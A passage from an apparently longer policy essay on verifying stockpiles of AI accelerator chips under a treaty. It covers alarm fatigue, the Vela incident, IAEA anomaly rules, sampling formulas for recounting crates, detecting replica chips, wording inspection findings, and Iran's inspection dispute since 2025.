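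Suppose also that 90 percent of false alarms last less than a second, but only 5 percent of real ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5, for a longer signal and 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.06, for a shorter one, so only the longer signals are worth checking. Ignoring the shorter ones would cut the false alarms to check from about 1,900 a year to 190, but the inspectorate would miss one real alarm in 20.

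This conclusion depends on how much damage a missed theft would do. If the stolen chips could help run a dangerous AI model, the damage might be far greater than $2.5 million, and at $250 million even the short signals are worth checking. The 5 percent figure would also rise if the host learned about the threshold and found a way to open a seal in a series of very short steps. The inspectorate should therefore keep the threshold secret if it can, and record and count the short signals even if nobody checks each one.

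Lowering the alarm threshold can overload analysts so much that they catch less tampering. Suppose half of all tampering sets off an alarm and analysts recognise 80 percent of those alarms as real, so they catch 40 percent of all tampering. A lower threshold raises the share that sets off an alarm to 60 percent but doubles the number of false alarms. If the tired analysts now recognise only 60 percent of the real alarms, they catch 36 percent of all tampering. These numbers are invented, but the hospital findings make the effect a realistic concern.

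Some evidence suggests that raising a threshold can be safe. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, another review, includes an American study that adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15 percent. Alarms requiring no action fell by 43 percent, with no loss of patient safety. But the study wasn't randomised, and a cheating host, unlike a patient's heart, would adapt to the new limits.

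Raising the threshold too far also causes the alarm to miss removals, which analysts are unlikely to notice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes between acting when an alarm sounds and relaxing when it is silent. People become less willing to act if there are many false alarms, and less willing to relax if the alarm misses many events. In most workplaces this second reaction gives some protection, because people who know that an alarm misses events keep checking for themselves. At a chip site, a removal might go undiscovered for months, and until then analysts would keep assuming that a silent alarm means nothing has been taken.

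Repairing whatever causes the false alarms avoids this trade-off. After the break-in, Y-12 replaced the cameras along its security fences, repaired the sensors and set a 24-hour limit for fixing critical equipment. The site claimed a "significant reduction" in false and nuisance alarms (Huotari, 2013, *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion*), though it gave no figures and had an obvious interest in reporting progress. The approach is still sensible. At a chip site, replacing a bad batch of connectors could prevent hundreds of false alarms without making any seal less sensitive.

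### When governments prefer the innocent explanation

Even if analysts examine an alarm thoroughly, their governments may not want to hear that it was real. Accusing the host of tampering could destroy an agreement that took years to negotiate, while blaming an accidentally broken seal would cause almost no diplomatic trouble.

The best-known dispute of this kind began on 22 September 1979, when an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. An atmospheric nuclear explosion produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent. The Vela satellites had recorded such flashes from dozens of known nuclear tests. Suspicion soon fell on Israel and South Africa.

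The White House asked a panel of outside scientists to assess the signal. Wright and De Geer (2017) explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the panel's main objection was an anomaly in the second flash. The strengths of the signals from the satellite's two light sensors didn't match as they should have if the light came from a distant explosion, which suggested a source close to the satellite. In mid-1980 the panel concluded that the signal was more probably sunlight reflected into the sensors by debris from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite, but it didn't rule out a nuclear explosion.

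The panel could also cite the lack of confirmation, since aircraft found no radioactive debris and no other satellite reported the flash. But the aircraft search is weak evidence against a test. According to a panel member's 2019 comments in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the satellite data placed the event only somewhere in the South Atlantic, and aircraft could easily miss a small radioactive cloud in an area that large.

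Taken together, the evidence makes a nuclear test the more likely explanation, though it isn't conclusive. The double flash had the shape characteristic of a nuclear explosion, and meteoroid fragments would have had to match both flashes by chance. The satellite was ten years old, so an ageing sensor could explain the mismatch. US Navy researchers reported underwater sounds consistent with an explosion, and laboratories found traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep.

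President Jimmy Carter seems to have leaned the same way, writing in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. But his government had helped negotiate peace between Israel and Egypt only a year earlier, and it was trying to win support for an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union that relied on satellites for verification. An unresolved signal was much more convenient than a confirmed test, which shows why a government might be content to leave such a question open. The sensor anomaly was still a real scientific problem, so this doesn't show that the panel's members were dishonest.

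Alarm fatigue can't explain the Vela dispute, because the satellites' double-flash detections had been very reliable. A chip inspectorate therefore needs protection against political pressure as well as alarm fatigue. Its technical staff could sign and date their assessment, with any dissenting opinions attached, before any member government comments on it. Governments could still decide to do nothing, but would find it harder to present a political decision as a technical finding.

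### Rules for closing an alarm

An analyst closes an alarm by recording a cause and ending the investigation. Several rules could prevent analysts from doing this carelessly, but some have much better evidence than others.

Unannounced test alarms have the strongest practical case. A small team could mix staged openings into the analysts' normal workload without telling them which were staged. The larger hospital study supports this indirectly. Nurses responded faster if they had earlier dealt with an alarm that required action, though those nurses may have had sicker patients. After the Y-12 break-in, the Energy Department also promised tests with little or no notice. It had good reason to keep them secret. A later review by the department's Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector at Y-12 had found a copy of a written test for the guards in a patrol vehicle the day before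 they were due to take it.

Tests can't make alarms that require action common. With almost 3,400 seal events a year, the inspectorate would need about 1,100 tests to make a quarter of all events require action. But about 180 tests a year, three or four a week, would be enough to measure how often analysts catch them. If analysts caught 162 of the 180, their true detection rate would probably be between 85 and 94 percent, and a fall to 80 percent the next year would be noticeable. Real tampering is far too rare to measure this. The main risk is that an analyst will mistake a real opening for a test, so analysts must treat every opening as real until the test team confirms that it staged the event.

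Some evidence supports requiring a second person to close each alarm. In the study by Bonafide and colleagues, research assistants classified 4,674 alarms and a physician then reviewed every one. The assistants had correctly identified 96.8 percent of the alarms that the physician thought required action, so the second review caught the roughly one in 31 of these that they had missed. But the physician was confirming the assistants' assessments, which may have encouraged agreement and left some errors uncaught.

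A second review catches more tampering if it is independent of the first. If two analysts each miss 20 percent of real tampering and work independently, together they will miss only 4 percent. If the second reads the first one's conclusion and approves it without looking at the records nine times out of ten, they will miss about 18 percent. The second reviewer should see the raw records before the first reviewer's explanation. Doing this for every alarm would double the work, so the inspectorate could do it for all the long openings and a random sample of the rest.

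A third rule would forbid analysts to close an alarm as an "equipment fault" unless somebody has found the fault. No one seems to have tested this rule in experiments, but the camera at Y-12 that needed only a breaker reset is a good argument for it, since anyone required to find the fault would have fixed it within minutes. But some faults leave no trace, and an analyst under pressure to clear a backlog might invent a cause. The inspectorate should therefore accept "no cause found" as an answer and not count it against the analyst.

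Each site should also keep a running record of its events, including those that analysts have closed, because six unexplained seal failures in the same row of crates may be significant even though one is not. Y-12's daily list of degraded equipment shows that keeping a record isn't enough, so a named person should review each site's history every month and write down what the failures mean together. The review should include problems reported as fixed. Podonsky told the House hearing that his inspectors found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008 and that the site addressed them in 2009, but that he believed conditions had deteriorated again by 2010 and 2011.

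Training and reminders have produced mixed results in hospitals. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* found that response times were about 15 to 23 percent shorter with a simple reminder. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a before-and-after study in two intensive care units, found no improvement in response times. An inspectorate could try reminders because they are cheap, but it shouldn't rely on them.

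Automated review is attractive because software can check the ten-thousandth alarm as thoroughly as the first. It could compare every seal signal with the camera pictures and repair records before an analyst saw it, and list any discrepancies. But the hospital research offers little direct evidence that this would work for detecting tampering. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes a way to label large numbers of hospital alarms according to whether they require action, which is a necessary step towards training such software. Reliable labels would be harder to get at a chip site. If the inspectorate trained its software on alarms that tired analysts had attributed to flat batteries, the software would learn to repeat any mistakes they had made. The test team's staged openings would make better training examples because the team knows what happened in each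 one.

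## What to do when the cause stays unknown

Even the best investigators will be unable to explain some failures at a chip storage site. Suppose the camera that went dark from 2 to 8 a.m. sent a normal status message ten minutes earlier, the host's technician threw away the old power supply, and nobody saw anything. More laboratory work won't help, but the inspectorate still has to decide what to do about the 31 crates in the camera's view.

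Inspectors can usually find out whether the chips are still there without knowing why the camera failed, because they can open the crates and look. The IAEA (2022) takes the same approach to nuclear material in its current safeguards glossary. A problem with a camera or seal doesn't necessarily mean anyone has removed material, and the agency ultimately resolves it by verifying the material itself.

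Knowing why the monitoring failed may not show whether any chips are missing, because a host can take a crate during a genuine accident, and someone can tamper with the monitoring without taking anything. An inspectorate should therefore open the crates before it spends three weeks investigating a dead power supply.

### Sorting events by what else was watching

Investigators can sort events into three classes. An event is "explained" if investigators have found the cause. It is "covered" if the cause is unknown but other equipment shows that no chips left. It is "open" if the cause is unknown and no other equipment was monitoring the crates.

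| Event | Class | What the inspectorate should do |
|---|---|---|
| A power supply burns out, the laboratory confirms it, and a second camera recorded the same crates throughout | Explained | Repair the camera |
| A storm cuts the region's power for three days, and the site's batteries last for two | Explained | Recount, because nothing watched the hall on the third day |
| A healthy camera stops for six hours, but the seals in its view report no openings and the door cameras show nothing leaving | Covered | Record the event and look out for similar ones |
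| The same camera stops, and the seals and door cameras fail with it | Open | Recount |
| A laboratory finds a forged seal on a crate | Explained | Recount, and report tampering |

Classing the storm as "explained" can make it seem safer than an open event, although the inspectorate knows no more about what happened on the storm's third day than it does about an open event. The inspectorate should therefore check whether anything covered the gap before it considers the cause, and recount after every uncovered gap that was long enough for a removal. The cause still matters for repairs, the site's long-term record and any accusation.

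"Covered" is the easiest class to abuse, because an analyst with a backlog can nearly always name some other device that was running. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets a better standard for pairs of independent devices, requiring both to cover every plausible route for removing material. A seal on the lid doesn't cover the removal of a whole crate, and a door camera may miss an accelerator in a rucksack. The six-hour failure in the table counts as covered only because the seals and the door cameras make up for each other's blind spots. An inspector should still check the sides of the crates for holes at the next visit.

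### How the IAEA handles anomalies

The IAEA has separate terms for problems of different seriousness. In the current glossary, a "safeguards implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency, such as one between a plant's records and its camera footage. An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diverted material, or any other issue that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state.

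The agency's examples of possible anomalies include evidence of tampering, refusal of access, and failure to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". A storm that destroys a camera could therefore be classed with sabotage. This is sensible, since inspectors may know equally little about the material in both cases. But it is unfair to an honest host, because journalists who read that a site has an anomaly are unlikely to look up the definition and may suspect tampering.

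The rule for discrepancies is stricter. If the agency can't attribute a discrepancy to an innocent cause or otherwise explain it satisfactorily, it may determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing". A chip inspectorate should recount before making a similar finding, because it can count accelerators exactly and doesn't need to infer a loss from an unexplained record.

The 2001 edition also defined grades for surveillance results. A result was "acceptable" if the equipment had worked properly, its data confirmed the operator's declarations and there was no sign of tampering. It was "not acceptable" after, for example, a broken seal or an interruption in the lighting, and inspectors then had to carry out follow-up actions set in advance. "Inconclusive" applied only when a normal activity that the operator had declared beforehand interfered with the surveillance. The current edition's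 chapter on surveillance no longer defines these grades. The grades would suit chip sites quite well, because a result could be "not acceptable" without anybody being at fault, though a host would surely prefer a milder term.

The IAEA has also set itself time limits for resolving anomalies. According to the FDD paper on the agency's reporting, in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goal at a facility only if it had resolved anomalies within the limit. It could claim to have partly met the goal if it ran over by up to 30 percent, but a longer overrun counted as a failure. The goal measured the agency's own performance, even where the state had caused the delay.

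A chip inspectorate could base its time limit on how soon stolen chips become dangerous. The IAEA similarly uses estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components, which range from seven to ten days for plutonium metal to one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Chips need no conversion, only installation. If 16 H100s need two years for the training run that the draft treaty forbids, 800 would need about two weeks once installed. A recount should therefore start within days and finish within about a week.

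A recount after an unexplained failure depends on the host's cooperation. Under standard IAEA agreements, a state must tell the agency by the fastest means available if anyone breaks a seal, even by accident or in an emergency. If the agency finds the state's explanations inadequate, it can conduct a special inspection, but it must consult the state first and needs the state's agreement to visit additional places. That can take a long time. In 2021, the agency waited 73 days to see its cameras from Karaj. A chip agreement could avoid most of this by giving inspectors a standing right to open crates after any monitoring gap that no other system covered. A host could still refuse entry, but it would be breaking a clear rule.

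### Recounting the example site

If a single camera fails and nothing else covers its crates, inspectors should open all 31 crates. This takes one working day if a team needs 15 minutes to open each crate and count its 80 accelerators.

A power cut that darkens the whole hall is harder to handle, because opening all 625 crates at that speed would take about four weeks. Inspectors can easily spot missing crates by counting, but a clever host would empty some crates and leave them in place. Inspectors can open a random sample to find those.

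Suppose the host has emptied ten crates, which held 800 accelerators. If inspectors open a fraction f of all the crates, each emptied crate has a chance of about 1 − f of staying shut, and the chance that all ten stay shut is about (1 − f)^10. For a 95 percent chance of opening at least one, this must equal 0.05, which makes f about 0.26. The IAEA uses the same reasoning in its general formula for sample sizes:

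n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here n is the number of crates to open, N is the total number of crates, D is the number of emptied crates inspectors want to be able to catch, and β is the chance of missing them all. With N = 625, D = 10 and β = 0.05, this approximate formula gives n = 162, and an exact calculation gives 161. At 15 minutes a crate, the work takes about five days.

| Crates emptied | Accelerators missing | Crates to open for a 50 percent chance of detection | For 90 percent | For 95 percent |
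|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 313 | 563 | 594 |
| 10 | 800 | 42 | 129 | 162 |
| 125 | 10,000 | 4 | 12 | 15 |

Sampling is thus much better at catching a large theft than a small one. The 162 sampled crates would include a single emptied crate only 26 percent of the time. The parties must therefore agree beforehand on how large a loss matters. The IAEA sets such a threshold for each type of material, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium. A chip agreement would need an equivalent, and there is no obvious right answer. Ten crates is defensible because the 800 accelerators they hold could carry out a forbidden training run in about two weeks, but a state that fears the secret use of an existing model would want a far lower threshold.

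A target of 95 percent is also strict by nuclear standards. The IAEA's common verification levels are 20, 50 and 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. The high level would require checking 129 crates, saving about a day.

Finding every sampled crate full is good evidence only against a theft at least as large as the sample was designed to catch. In the earlier calculation, a camera failure with a seal alarm on the same day had a 13 percent chance of being tampering. If any tampering would have emptied at least ten crates, finding all 162 sampled crates full reduces that chance to less than 1 percent. If the host might have emptied just one crate, the chance falls only to about 10 percent.

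After arriving, inspectors should draw crate numbers at random, and nobody should move anything between the draw and the count. Otherwise the host could refill the chosen crates with accelerators from other crates. If inspectors find even one accelerator missing, they should stop sampling and open every crate.

### Finding substitutes

Inspectors can't expose convincing replicas by counting items. The IAEA calculates the chance of detection by multiplying the chance of selecting a falsified item by the chance of recognising it as false. If the chance of recognising it is close to zero, the chance of detection is too, however many crates inspectors open.

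Inspectors therefore also have to check the cryptographic keys of some chips. The same formula applied to single accelerators, with N = 50,000 and D = 800, gives a sample of only 187. A random sample of that size from the whole stock would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 800 replicas, even if the host had spread them thinly over hundreds of crates. The sampled accelerators would come from about 162 different crates on average, so inspectors could combine the tests with the count.

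The test must also be reliable. If it recognised only 80 percent of replicas, the chance of catching the host would fall from 95 to about 91 percent, which is tolerable. But a larger sample wouldn't help against replicas that carry extracted keys.

A host with several sites could also borrow real accelerators from one site to fill the crates at another. The IAEA lists borrowing among the known ways to hide a diversion, and sometimes inspects several facilities at the same time to prevent it. At chip sites, the inspectorate could detect borrowing by checking the keys, if it has recorded which key belongs in which crate.

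### Which gaps to tolerate

The best argument for treating every uncovered gap as serious is that a cheating host will exploit any exception. If the inspectorate ignores gaps of up to ten minutes, the host will arrange gaps of nine, which is long enough to remove a crate by forklift. Ten such gaps would let the host take 800 accelerators without triggering an investigation. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion", the removal of a significant amount in many small steps. A rule without exceptions also means the inspectorate doesn't have to decide, under pressure from the host's allies, whether a particular gap was short enough to ignore.

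The best argument for tolerating short gaps in camera coverage is that nobody could recount the accelerators after every one. Cameras restart after software updates and lose their connections for a few seconds. If each of the 600 camera systems restarted once a month, the network would have 7,200 short gaps a year, and each site would have almost one every working day. Constant recounts would also wear out seals and connectors, and give the people who handle the accelerators more chances to steal them.

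Failures can be judged by the same test as the gaps between a working camera's still pictures, which are harmless if they are too short for someone to remove a crate. If trials in the actual hall show that the fastest crew needs two minutes to get a crate out of a camera's view, a 30-second gap between two pictures of the same undisturbed crates is harmless, while a ten-minute gap is long enough for a removal.

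The IAEA accepts a similar compromise in its statistics. Before it tests whether a difference in a plant's accounts means that material is missing, it generally sets the chance of a false alarm at about 1 percent. It does this to limit the number of false anomalies it has to investigate, but some real losses will always go undetected as a result.

The inspectorate should treat a gap as serious if it was long enough for a removal, and tolerate shorter ones. The host might find a faster method than the trial crew did, so the inspectorate needs some protection in case it misjudges how long a removal takes. It could open 42 random crates on each quarterly visit, whether or not anything had failed. If ten crates had been emptied, each visit would have a 50 percent chance of detecting the loss, and four visits together would have a 94 percent chance. The inspectorate would open 168 crates a year,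 about as much work as one recount after a power cut. However, these checks might take months to discover a loss, long after the host had finished a two-week training run, so they would work mainly as a deterrent.

### Wording a finding

When a recount finds every chip but nobody knows why the camera failed, the inspectorate has to say so without accusing the host or clearing it. The IAEA has long used this kind of wording. In its implementation report for 2014, it said it had "found no indication" of diversion in most countries. For Iran, it concluded that declared material had remained in peaceful use but was "unable to conclude" that all material had. For North Korea, where it had not carried out safeguards that year, it could not draw any conclusion. Governments could learn from this wording how much the inspectors knew in each case, without the IAEA accusing any country.

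Inspectors can also withhold a favourable conclusion because of an unresolved problem without treating it as grounds for an unfavourable one. The agency concludes that all of a state's material is in peaceful use only after it has addressed every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency it has found. A chip inspectorate could likewise refuse to confirm a site's stock until it had finished a recount, then confirm it even if the cause remained unknown.

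"No indication" has one serious drawback, which is that inspectors who looked hard and inspectors who hardly looked can both write it truthfully. A chip inspectorate can avoid this by stating what it checked. After the six-hour camera failure, it might write:

> Camera 14 did not record between 02:00 and 08:00 on 3 March. We do not know why. On 6 March, inspectors opened all 31 crates in its view and counted 2,480 accelerators, the declared number. They tested 92 chosen at random, and all were genuine. If one full crate had held replicas, this test would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one replica. We draw no conclusion about the cause of the failure.

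If inspectors had been unable to open the crates, the inspectorate should instead state in the last sentences that it can't confirm the accelerators are still there. Writing "no evidence of removal" would then be true but misleading. The inspectorate should also write "did not record", which is neutral and easy to translate, rather than "malfunction", which implies an accident, or "incident", which suggests that somebody did something.

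The host should hear about an uncovered gap immediately, since its staff have to preserve the evidence. How soon other governments should know is less obvious. The IAEA usually sends the inspected state a preliminary statement within 60 days of an inspection, listing any discrepancies and noting whether it has resolved them. Sixty days is too slow for chips, and a statement to the host alone would leave rival governments dependent on rumours. But sending every party a separate notice about each failed camera would mean about one notice a week across the network, and some newspapers would report each one as a scandal.

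A reasonable compromise is to notify all parties within a few days only if a monitoring gap was long enough for someone to remove chips and nothing else covered it. A second notice would report the result of the recount. All other events could go into a quarterly table. The notices should leave out details that would help a thief, and the host should be able to attach its own comments.

The inspectorate should also agree on the standard phrases before it needs them, because it can be tempted to soften a finding, and fixed phrases would at least make the softening noticeable. According to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a former IAEA official and a former US diplomat said that the agency had sometimes played down problems for political reasons, including to avoid confrontation with Iran. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

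### Iran since June 2025

In Iran's recent dispute with the IAEA, unlike in an unexplained camera failure, everybody knows why the inspectors can't see. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but that day a 12-day bombing campaign began, in which Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

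Seventeen months later, in a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It also could not verify the status of Iran's stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September, but its reactor runs on low-enriched Russian uranium, so they learned little about the stockpile.

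Iran gives its reasons openly. It told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, and it promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential. These worries are understandable for a country whose plants had just been bombed. The host of a chip storage site might similarly fear that an inspector's floor plan would leak to an enemy planning an air strike.

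But even a sincere reason doesn't show where the uranium is. In the classification above, the event is "explained" but nothing has covered the gap, which makes it far more worrying than most open events at a chip site. It also meets the IAEA's definition of an anomaly on two grounds, because access is restricted and because a safeguards objective has not been met, whatever the reason. Inspectors can't use the usual remedy of measuring the material, because they can't reach it.

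The agency has sharpened its wording but has not accused Iran of diversion. It called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern" that it and Iran needed to resolve "with the utmost urgency". It also suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the return of inspectors and said it was ready to resume work at short notice. A chip inspectorate could offer similar steps to a host that felt threatened, such as a count at the doors before a full inspection of the hall.

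On 9 September 2026, 23 members of the agency's Board of Governors voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council without waiting for proof that any material had moved. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to CNN, the vote followed from a June 2025 resolution, passed before the American strikes, that declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council, so the report may have little effect. A veto could also block action under a chip agreement that relied on the Council to enforce access, particularly if the host were a permanent member or a close ally of one.

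If inspectors do return, they may be unable to tell whether missing uranium was buried by the bombs or removed. The same could happen at a chip site after a fire or an air strike, when 800 missing accelerators might be crushed under the roof. One rule in the draft treaty would help. It counts a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so the host would have to let inspectors sift the rubble before it could write off any chips.
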